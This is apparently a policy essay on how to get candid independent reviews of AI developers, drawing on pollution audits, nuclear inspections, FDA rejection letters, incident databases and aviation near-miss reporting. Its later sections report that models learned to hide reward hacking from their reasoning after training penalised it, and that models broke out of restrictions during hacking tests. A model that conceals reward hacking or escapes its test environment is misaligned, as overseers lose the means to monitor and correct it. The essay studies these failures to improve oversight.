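Pollution also fell modestly. Six months after the last audit, the reformed group's average was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to roughly the 42nd percentile. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and would now learn how much they really emitted.

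Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't establish how much each contributed. It's unclear, for example, whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat visits. They did find some non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonus for accuracy helped on its own. The audit reports went to the plant and the regulator, so the experiment is evidence about how to get honest reviews when a bad result has serious consequences, rather than about the effect of publishing them.

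The Gujarat evidence is still a warning for Illinois. The state's ban on tying an auditor's fee to the result doesn't stop a developer that dislikes this year's audit from looking for a different auditor next year. Even when the fee is fixed, the hope of repeat business can encourage leniency. Under a system closer to Gujarat's, the state would assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers, and a second team would rerun a fifth of the tests without warning.

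Parts of that would be difficult in AI because there are few qualified reviewers, and the developer would have to keep the exact version of the model and monitor that the first team tested. Two competent teams might also disagree about whether a safety argument holds, whereas a repeated pollution reading is much easier to compare with the original. Brundage and colleagues discuss funding reviews through insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy, but think there is too little evidence to recommend any of these options.

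Developers are choosing and paying some of their own reviewers. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building up this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

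Accenture has many other clients, so losing Anthropic as a client would probably hurt it less than losing access to Anthropic would hurt a small non-profit. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and a harsh report on a leading model could make those customers hesitate. Neither fact shows that its reviews will be lenient. Still, given what happened in Gujarat, relying on a reviewer's reputation alone would be unwise, and a second team could repeat some of Accenture's tests for a small fraction of the planned investment.

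### Staff and reviewers who hold back

An honest reviewer also needs staff to answer candidly. An engineer who knows that the monitor skips an hour every night might tell the reviewer informally, but keep quiet if the remark could end up in a newspaper. The reviewer might also mention a doubtful practice in a private letter but leave it out of a public report. Organisations have used this argument for decades to keep their reviews secret.

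After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other plants. It grades the plant but doesn't publish the grade. A bad grade still has consequences, because the heads of the utilities learn of one another's results and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, runs similar confidential reviews around the world. Both organisations say that secrecy lets staff and reviewers speak frankly.

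The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes a more open approach. Governments invite its Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) to inspect a plant for about three weeks and report its weaknesses. The agency normally releases the report after 90 days unless the government objects, and a team usually returns about a year and a half later to check what the plant has done in response. The IAEA has carried out more than 200 of these missions since the early 1980s, so the prospect of a public report hasn't stopped governments from asking for them.

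That is reassuring about the number of reviews, but it is weaker evidence of their candour. Governments decide which plants to put forward and can keep an embarrassing report private. The missions also average only about five a year, for more than 400 reactors worldwide, while WANO reviews plants everywhere on a regular cycle. A fair test would compare what the two kinds of team found at the same plant at about the same time. Outsiders can't make that comparison because WANO's reports are secret, so the claim that secrecy produces franker reviews remains unproven.

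INPO's reviews may be franker, but managers can ignore a report that stays private. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, describes such a case. INPO had criticised the running of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the utility's managers did little. In 1987, the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the utility's board, and the top two executives left.

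From the early 2000s, the UK government arranged "gateway reviews" of its large projects. A small team from outside the project interviewed staff for a few days, then sent the official in charge a short confidential report with a red, amber or green rating. In 2005, soon after the Freedom of Information Act came into force, the government received requests for two early reviews of its plan for national identity cards. It refused, arguing that publication would make officials less open with reviewers and lead reviewers to write blander reports.

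The Information Commissioner ordered the government to release the reviews in 2006, and a tribunal agreed in 2007. The High Court set aside the tribunal's decision in 2008, mainly because the tribunal had improperly relied on a parliamentary committee's opinion. A second tribunal again ordered release, and the government complied in March 2009. The government had based its case on senior officials' predictions about the effects of release. The tribunals doubted that experienced civil servants would stop telling reviewers the truth, since they had a duty to be frank and the reports did not name them.

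In 2013, the government began publishing yearly ratings for most of its largest projects, several months after reviewers had given them. The first report rated 8 of 191 projects red, and the equivalent report ten years later rated more than 20 of 244 red, so reviewers had not stopped giving bad ratings. The two figures can't show whether reviewers became harsher or softer, because by then the projects had changed and the government had reduced the scale from five colours to three.

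Publication may have distorted at least one rating. In 2014, the government labelled Universal Credit, its troubled reform of welfare payments, "reset" instead of giving it a colour, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee worried that this might have been an attempt to avoid scrutiny. The new label was easy to notice because every other project had a colour. The government still kept most of the underlying reports private, and nobody measured whether interviews became less frank. The experience is therefore good evidence that reviewers can keep publishing bad verdicts, but weak evidence about what would happen if they published everything staff told them.

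**Environmental audits in American states.** Many companies audit their own compliance with environmental law. Beginning with Oregon in 1993, about half the American states passed laws to encourage these audits. Many of the laws made the audits privileged, so a company could keep them out of court. Supporters said that companies wouldn't look for violations if prosecutors and neighbours could use the results against them.

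Some states passed audit privilege laws and others didn't, so this claim can be tested. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers in 1998 and found no significant difference between the two groups of states in how often plants audited themselves. Privilege may have had little effect because federal authorities did not recognise it, so a company could still worry that an audit would be used in a federal case. The survey also measured only how many audits companies said they carried out, not whether the auditors wrote down everything they found.

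Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford (2011) studied hazardous-waste facilities in Michigan, which has a privilege law. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to audit themselves, and auditing had no significant effect on long-run compliance. The reluctance of poor performers fits the commissioning example, in which the organisations most likely to fail are the least eager for a review. But the Michigan facilities were reluctant even with legal protection, so confidentiality alone may not persuade the worst performers to seek reviews.

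In all three fields, people said that openness would reduce candour, but nobody measured candour. The existing measurements cover the number of reviews or the ratings they gave, and they show less damage than the predictions implied.

### Candour inside AI companies

AI developers also have reason to worry that people suing them could obtain what reviewers write down. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that suffered a large data breach in 2019. The bank had a security firm investigate, and customers suing the bank demanded the report. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand it over. An AI developer that shares internal documents with reviewers could face similar demands, while a rival that refuses a review creates fewer documents for its opponents to request.

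This problem also affects confidential reviews, such as the Capital One report, which was never meant for the public. Publication makes it worse, since a lawyer who reads about a failed review knows which documents to ask for. The developer can require reviewers to give notice of any legal demand and to ask the court to restrict who sees the material, but these steps protect trade secrets better than they protect the developer from liability.

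Charnock and colleagues warn that employees might censor themselves around embedded reviewers or move sensitive conversations to channels the reviewers can't see. But employees might also tell reviewers about problems they have never raised with management. No one has yet measured either effect at an AI company, so it's unclear which is larger.

Developers could easily discourage such confidences while trying to protect their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. One idea was to have company employees observe the embedded teams as they work. An engineer is much less likely to mention the monitor's missing hour while a colleague is taking notes. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at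 one company from working at another at the same time. This would limit leaks but could make the evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

Reviewers need access to a developer's next model, so they already have reason to keep the developer happy. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can implicitly pressure reviewers to avoid damaging findings. METR, for example, has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its decisions about what to publish. Brundage and colleagues also warn that hostile press coverage of safety incidents could lead developers to obscure information and reviewers to soften their conclusions.

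Contracts could reduce the pressure without removing it. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed, and protecting them from lawsuits over work within the agreed scope. The drawback of rotation is that each new team has to learn how the developer's systems work.

The company's control over the final text matters at least as much. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly promised editorial freedom in September. According to the sources in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies still wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that reviewers it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it keeps a right to review and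 approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details without approving whole reports, and that reviewers can disclose that large cuts were made.

Anthropic's distinction is understandable, since an inexperienced reviewer is more likely to misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But readers have had the least chance to judge a new firm's independence. A right to correct errors and remove secrets would address Anthropic's worry without letting the company block a verdict.

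Removing secrets can weaken a report. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

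### The case for open evidence

Cotra argued in September 2026 that reviews have to be open when they assess the risk of people losing control of highly capable AI systems, because there is no settled standard to review against. A reviewer in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit, so a confidential audit could still be clear to the regulator. Nobody has an equivalent limit for loss of control, or an agreed way to measure how close a company is to it. Cotra considers most developers' claims on the subject too vague to prove or disprove, and thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

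Cotra thinks outside reviewers should spend less time on verdicts and more on producing evidence, as scientists do, and should publish as much of it as possible so that readers can reach their own conclusions. She expects three benefits. Developers would learn about one another's methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard to arrange privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help write the missing standards. Readers could also judge the reviewers, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

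The last benefit best addresses the problem of lenient reviewers. If a reviewer publishes only the word "pass", the developer still benefits from the publicity, but nobody can tell whether the tests were easy. If the reviewer also publishes the tests and results, other experts can spot an easy test, much as the Gujarat agency could spot a false reading. Publishing verdicts without evidence is therefore most likely to encourage lenient reviews.

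Cotra's employer, METR, would benefit from rules that favour reviewers who share its scientific approach. The argument is also less persuasive for narrow claims. If a developer says its monitor catches 95% of a specified set of harmful actions, a second team could check the figure in private and publish a short but meaningful verdict.

Reviewers can publish evidence without publishing everything employees say. A reviewer could publish how often the monitor missed a harmful action but keep private the interview in which an engineer explained why. Staff would then have less reason to hold back, and readers could still check the main result. Trade secrets would remain a problem, though, because developers may guard measurements more closely than conclusions, as Anthropic did with METR's November 2026 assessment.

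## What other developers learn from published failures

A published failure can improve another developer's safety work in two ways. That developer may fear that reviewers will expose it next, or its engineers may learn from the report that their system has the same fault. Suppose a reviewer reports that one company's monitor skips an hour every night. Out of fear, a rival might tidy up whatever a reviewer is likely to examine, including things the report never mentioned. A rival that learns from the report will check whether its own monitor ever stops.

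Other developers can learn from a published failure if it includes the technical details, even if the company that failed stays anonymous. For fear of failing to motivate them, they need to know which company failed and see that it was harmed, but they don't need the details. METR's joint report on four developers, for example, put little pressure on any one of them, but an engineer elsewhere could still have learned from the weaknesses it described. Learning can also help a small developer that doesn't expect a review for years.

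### From a report to a repair

A rival learns from a report only if the reviewer states what caused the failure. Somebody at the rival then has to read the report, recognise the same weakness in the company's own systems, and get the company to change something.

A rival company's repair depends on several steps, so it can be unlikely even when each step is fairly likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the published report gives the cause, a 70% chance that the right engineer at the rival reads it, a 50% chance that the engineer recognises the weakness, and an 80% chance that the company then acts. The chance of a repair is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 22%. Even if two rivals share the fault, the chance that at least one repairs it is only about 39%.

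A verdict alone doesn't help other developers find the same problem in their own systems. An engineer who reads only that a monitor caught 80% of harmful actions instead of 95% doesn't know what to look for, but could check for the missing hour in minutes if the review described it. Redactions are especially harmful here because explaining a cause often means describing how the company built its system.

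Developers may find it harder to recognize a published failure in their own systems when it takes a different form. Suppose a report describes a monitor that stopped overnight, while a rival's monitor runs all night but drops actions whenever its queue is full. An engineer at the rival who reads the report narrowly will decide that it doesn't apply, but one who learns from it that a monitor can stop recording actions without anyone noticing will probably find the full queue. The reviewer can help by suggesting a test that works on any design, such as sending the monitor a harmless marked action every minute and counting how many it records.

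A company can also recognise a weakness and leave it alone, perhaps because a repair is expensive.

### Rockets, airlines and railways

Management researchers have looked for this kind of learning in industries where failures are hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied orbital launch attempts between 1957 and 2004. They estimated how an organisation's chance of failing its next launch changed as it and other organisations accumulated successes and failures. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and the benefit of a failure faded more slowly. They improved after other organisations' failures as well as their own.

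The result for other organisations' failures is less certain. The cumulative number of those failures rose over the same decades in which materials, computers and suppliers improved, so it is hard to separate the effect of learning from them from the effect of those improvements. The Soviet Union also kept many of its failed launches secret, so a count of all failures includes some that Western engineers couldn't have studied and is a poor measure of what publication contributed.

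Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan examined accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997 in *Learning from Complexity* (2002). They found that accident rates fell more after errors with varied causes than after errors with similar ones. They attribute this to managers searching more deeply when the record is varied, whereas a string of similar errors makes it easy to blame the pilot. The effect held mainly for specialist airlines, while generalist airlines benefited more from other airlines' experience and from general advances in technology.

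Airlines have two advantages that AI developers lack. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and publishes a probable cause, so airlines usually don't have to work out what went wrong themselves. The aviation regulator can then order every airline that flies the same aircraft to replace a dangerous part. Some of the safety improvement that looks like learning may have come from airlines following such orders.

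Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) studied when American freight railways learned from one another between 1975 and 2001. They compared each railway's accident record with the record it could be expected to aim for, given its own past and its peers' performance. Railways close to that target learned mainly from their own experience. Those far from it, in either direction, learned less from their own experience and more from other railways'. If AI developers behave similarly, the companies least interested in a rival's failed review will be those that think their own safety record is about normal, which could be most of the industry most of the time.

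All these researchers used later accidents to infer whether organisations had learned. They didn't observe an engineer reading about a crash and changing a procedure, and they didn't compare failures that became public with similar ones that stayed secret. Their work makes it plausible that organisations learn from one another, at least when everyone can see the failure and experts explain it, but it gives no figure that would apply to AI.

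Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) provides a more direct test from drug development. It examined what companies did with their own projects after news that a competitor had abandoned one. When the competitor's project was for the same disease market and used the same technology, companies became more than twice as likely to abandon theirs. If they cared only about competition, the news should have encouraged them to continue, since it left them more of the market. The similarity between projects mattered, as we would expect if companies must recognize that a failure is relevant to their own work before they act on it. However, abandoning a doomed drug saves a company money, while fixing a safety fault usually costs money, so the drug companies had a much stronger reason to act on the news.

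### Letters rejecting new drugs

The drug industry also offers the closest parallel to a published failed review. When a company applies to sell a new drug in the United States, experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) check the evidence for its claim that the drug is safe and effective. If the FDA can't approve the application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies. For decades the FDA kept these letters confidential while an application remained unapproved, so investors, patients and other drug companies usually depended on what the applicant chose to announce.

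In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues, then at the FDA, compared 61 letters in which the agency declined to approve new drugs between 2008 and 2013 with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 separate statements about deficiencies, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the press release matched nothing in the letter. In these 24 cases, about two-fifths of the total, other developers could learn none of the agency's reasons from the company.

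Companies left very important information out of their press releases, though some omissions are reasonable because a press release is shorter than a regulator's letter. In 32 letters, the regulator called for a new clinical trial of safety or efficacy, and companies mentioned this in 19 of the press releases. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the companies disclosed this.

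AI developers in California and New York will write their own summaries of their risk assessments, and they have similar reasons to be selective. The letters suggest that a company's account of an unfavourable review is a poor substitute for the reviewer's own, even when the company is regulated and must be careful about what it tells investors.

The FDA began publishing letters in bulk in July 2025, starting with about 200 from 2020 to 2024, all for products it later approved. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said that drug developers had been playing a "guessing game" with the agency, so learning was part of the purpose. Not all of the first batch was new, because the agency often released such letters anyway in the file that accompanies an approval. In September it published 89 more, for applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to release future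 letters soon after sending them. These letters are more valuable to other companies, because unapproved drugs have no approval file in which the letters would otherwise appear.

No study appears to have measured whether later applicants avoid the mistakes described in the published letters. It is too early to tell for clinical trials, because a company that redesigned a trial in 2026 after reading a competitor's letter might not apply for approval until 2030. An effect on manufacturing faults should appear sooner, because a company can change a factory procedure in months. Researchers could also repeat Lurie's comparison with recent letters to see whether companies write franker press releases now that readers can check them. That would measure candour towards investors, though, and other developers could learn from the letters whether or not the press releases improved.

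### AI incident databases

The main attempts to build a shared record of AI failures are public incident databases. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID) because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. In McGregor's examples, a product manager planning a recommendation system for children could find the case of YouTube Kids recommending unsuitable videos and write requirements to prevent a repeat. An engineer working on a self-driving car could read about a Chinese camera system that flagged a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus, and add such images to the car's safety tests.

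These examples illustrated how learning might work. The evidence of demand in 2020 was requests to collaborate from accounting firms, consultancies, law firms and researchers.

Anyone can submit an incident to the AIID or to the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, and editors at both check submissions before publishing them. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 657 incidents in the AIID and 905 in the AIAAIC repository on 5 May 2024. The AIID's incident numbering passed 1,000 during 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a third collection, the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from news coverage. It did not accept public submissions when Agarwal and Nene wrote.

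The totals are weak evidence of how dangerous AI is or which collection is better. The AIAAIC repository accepts controversies, such as Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, as well as harms. The AIID depends heavily on a few volunteers. Agarwal and Nene found that one person had submitted 23% of its incidents and four named people had submitted about half.

The thin descriptions are a bigger problem for a developer trying to avoid someone else's mistake. Agarwal and Nene compared the databases' structures and found only six data fields in common, including the title, the date and the names of the system's developer and deployer. Neither database had enough detailed fields to identify what caused an incident. News articles sometimes explain the cause, but a journalist usually can't inspect the system. An engineer also can't search the database for, say, every case in which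 a monitor stopped working.

Near misses are scarce for a different reason. The AIID accepts them, but most of its reports came from the popular press, and journalists seldom hear about a near miss inside a company. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, and proposes a separate category of "issues" for risks that have not yet led to a known harm. Purely internal failures are even less likely to appear in the database. Anthropic itself took seven months to discover its January 2026 break-in, so no outside database could have warned other developers in the meantime.

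No published study shows that a developer changed its practice because of an entry in any of the three databases. The databases may still have an effect, since a product manager who reads about YouTube Kids and adds a requirement leaves no public trace, and prevented harms don't make the news. But the databases have existed for years, and the case for them still rests largely on an analogy with aviation, where accident reports do explain causes.

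The AIID's categories could support a better test. McGregor and colleagues call a later incident a "variant" if it involves the same system, the same causes and similar harms as a known one. Counting variants would help show whether the original developer had fixed its fault. To see whether other developers had learned from it, researchers would need to count their incidents with the same cause before and after the first report, which would require the database's editors to record causes.

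In computer security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system gives each publicly known software flaw a number. It had more than 141,000 entries when McGregor described it. Many companies use the same software, so a security tool can compare a company's installed programs with the list of flaws and alert the right person. This saves people much of the work of reading reports and recognising which flaws affect them. A fault in how one AI developer trains or monitors its models has no such number, and each rival has to work out for itself whether the fault applies.

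### One training mistake at three developers

Frontier developers have recently begun to describe some of their failures in enough detail for rivals to use. Three of them have made the same kind of mistake, so it is a useful test of whether developers learn from each other.

In 2025, METR asked Anthropic about the mistake of letting training penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). This may teach the model to hide misbehaviour, as OpenAI researchers demonstrated in March 2025. They advised developers against applying strong training pressure to the CoT.

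Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut, such as rewriting a test so that a broken program passes instead of repairing the program. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

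Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But Google gave the cause, the effect and a comparison, which is more than most incident reports contain.

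Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed the same kind of mistake.

| Developer and disclosure | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4 (October 2025) | Training had exposed the model's reasoning to grading, after unclear priorities about whether to avoid this |
| Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A technical error had exposed a very small number of episodes, mostly near the end of training |
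| Anthropic, on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Another error had exposed about 8% of episodes, and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
| OpenAI, on several models including GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026) | Some graders had seen the reasoning, including in up to 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's affected training |
| Anthropic, on six models (August 2026) | Further leaks had turned up; estimates ranged from 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview |
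| Google, on a small experimental run (October 2026) | A penalty for reward hacking had reached the reasoning |

Google's run may have come before its rivals published their accounts, so the order of the disclosures doesn't show that Google ignored them. Those accounts could even have contributed to Google's disclosure, by making the error less embarrassing to admit or by prompting Google to analyse an old run.

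Anthropic's record is more discouraging because it repeated a mistake it had itself described. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that after the first error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have reworked its development process to prevent another. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admitted in August that it had found more such leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. Its estimates for its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were still 2.7%. Anthropic had trouble acting on a known failure even with full access to its own code and staff, so a rival with only a few paragraphs to go on will probably find it harder.

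The companies already knew to avoid this pressure, at least after OpenAI's 2025 paper, but they lacked a reliable way to notice it. Redwood Research guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It suggests that someone who understood the problem could have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random samples of what the grader received. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that 100 random samples include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have a 99% chance of missing an error that affects 0.01% of episodes.

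To check for rare errors, Redwood Research proposes changing only the reasoning in a recorded episode and seeing whether the score changes. It estimates that a process to catch faulty training tasks would have taken one person a couple of weeks. Any developer could use these methods without confidential knowledge of Anthropic's models, so the methods are probably more useful to a rival than the percentage of episodes affected.

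OpenAI found its own cases with a similar tool. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that OpenAI built a system to detect graders that could see the model's reasoning, then used it to scan past training runs. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's disclosures led OpenAI to build the system, although its engineers almost certainly knew about them.

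That review also shows how an outside reader can improve a report for other developers. Redwood Research struggled to evaluate an early draft because OpenAI had left out crucial information, and OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions. The report still lacks the total amount of such training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive, though the amount of harm may depend on it. Without that figure, a rival can still copy the scan but will find it harder to judge how much to worry about its own past errors.

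Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its safety argument, so keeping it readable had not been a top priority. A rival that reads the report may also have decided that readable reasoning is unimportant, in which case the report would not lead it to fix the problem.

### Eleven months without a biological filter

Anthropic's August report included a failure that other developers should find easier to check for. Anthropic uses filters that read conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not cover the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted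 these people, but many of the vendors had no checks that could keep out a would-be attacker.

A setting meant for internal use caused the failure by switching off both the blocking and the logging. Without the logs, Anthropic's reviewers had no alarms to investigate and no sign that any were missing.

Afterwards, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. It still raised its February assessment of this risk from "very low" to "low", because that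 assessment had not covered the platforms.

Anthropic said that it disclosed such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps, and its disclosure gives them most of what they need to do so. An engineer at another company can list every route by which people reach a model, including those used by contractors, staff and test accounts, then send a forbidden request through each one and check that the filter blocks it and the log records it. The engineer doesn't need Anthropic's software or any knowledge of how its filter works. One setting can disable both a safeguard and the log that would show it was off, and this lesson also applies to the monitor that skips an hour.

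It is unknown whether any other developer ran this check. The Next Web observed in August that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about their own safeguards. A developer that checked and found no gap would have little to announce, and one that found a gap might have fixed it quietly. The EU's AI Office or an Illinois auditor could easily find out by asking each developer what it tested after Anthropic's disclosure, and when.

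### A search that began with a rival's failure

In one case, a frontier developer seems to have found faults of its own because of another company's. Mowshowitz writes that events at OpenAI prompted the search in which Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's models had got around their restrictions, while Anthropic's break-ins began with a contractor's mistake. Anthropic therefore had to draw a broad lesson from OpenAI's trouble, that models under test might be reaching real systems, and search its own records for signs of this. Anthropic made this difficult connection after an incident that had made the news and harmed another company. A reviewer's finding that a monitor might fail would attract much less attention.

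Fear could also explain the search. After OpenAI's break-in, Anthropic could expect journalists and legislators to ask whether its own models had done the same, and it would have wanted to know the answer first. Either motive would have led to the same search, so we can't infer the motive from the outcome.

Anthropic reports that its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and that it has added tests for it in response. One test gives a model a hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted systems and is misconfigured so that the model can go outside them. Any developer that gives its models hacking exercises could copy this idea from the published description.

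## Confidential near-miss reporting as an alternative

Since 1976, people in American aviation have shared mistakes through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which does not name those who made them. If a similar scheme worked for AI, engineers could learn from one another's failures without the publicity that may make companies avoid reviews.

### How a pilot reports a mistake

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but United had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew had the same misunderstanding and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021).

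The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots and controllers had a reason not to report their own mistakes, because the FAA could suspend their licences. By 15 August, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, it had signed an agreement with NASA. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA wanted a third party with no regulatory or enforcement authority, because the reports were often sensitive. NASA redesigned the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which replaced the FAA's version in April 1976.

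Suppose a pilot climbs to 11,000 feet when a controller has cleared the aircraft only to 10,000. The FAA could impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the pilot has ten days to report the mistake to NASA, counted from when it happened or from when the pilot noticed it or should have. If the pilot reports in time, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence, and it doesn't apply if the FAA has found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years. Controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can also report.

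Two analysts at NASA, typically former pilots or controllers, read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the pilot to clarify it. NASA then returns the part of the form with the pilot's name as proof of filing and destroys the original. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it, such as an airport, but it can't order anyone to act. It also puts selected reports in a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

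### Evidence that the system works

By the end of 2023, the ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts. Some alerts clearly led to corrections. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a stretch of pavement for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for waiting aircraft to circle, and said it would correct them. But NASA chose these examples, and in a third case on its list of successes, the airport involved already knew about the problem.

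Recipients took the alerts seriously from the start. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records that NASA sent 130 alerts in the first quarter of operation and received responses to 108. NASA sent about one alert for every 11 reports in that quarter, but only about one for every 600 between 2014 and 2023. Many recent reports probably describe familiar slips, and some pilots presumably file mainly to protect their licences.

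Flying on American airlines has become much safer since 1976, but nobody can tell how much of the improvement is due to the ASRS. The TWA crash also led the FAA to require large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the ground is too close. Airlines later added collision alarms, better simulators and more reliable engines. All American airlines got the reporting system at the same time, so researchers have no comparison group. The number of reports doesn't measure danger either, since it rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023 while flying became safer.

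### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later searched existing records for earlier close calls there between aeroplanes and helicopters, and reported the results in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

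| Record | Period | Close calls near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 encounters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 were within 1,500 feet and 200 feet |
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
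| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

The figure of 15,214 overstates the danger, because pilots are allowed to pass within a mile of each other if they keep the other aircraft in sight. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are more worrying. In March 2025, the NTSB's chair said the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal, but the final report attributes the data to radar. The source matters for AI because the voluntary reports caught far fewer close calls than the automatic records did.

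The ASRS received a clear warning in April 2024, nine months before the collision. An airline pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter that air traffic control had not mentioned, while coming in to land. The pilot suggested better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters over the river.

Several organisations held part of the evidence, but none put it together in time. The Army's system contained no near misses from the area. The airline and the pilots' union told investigators they had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters there. The FAA had radar data but did not routinely combine records of close encounters for analysis.

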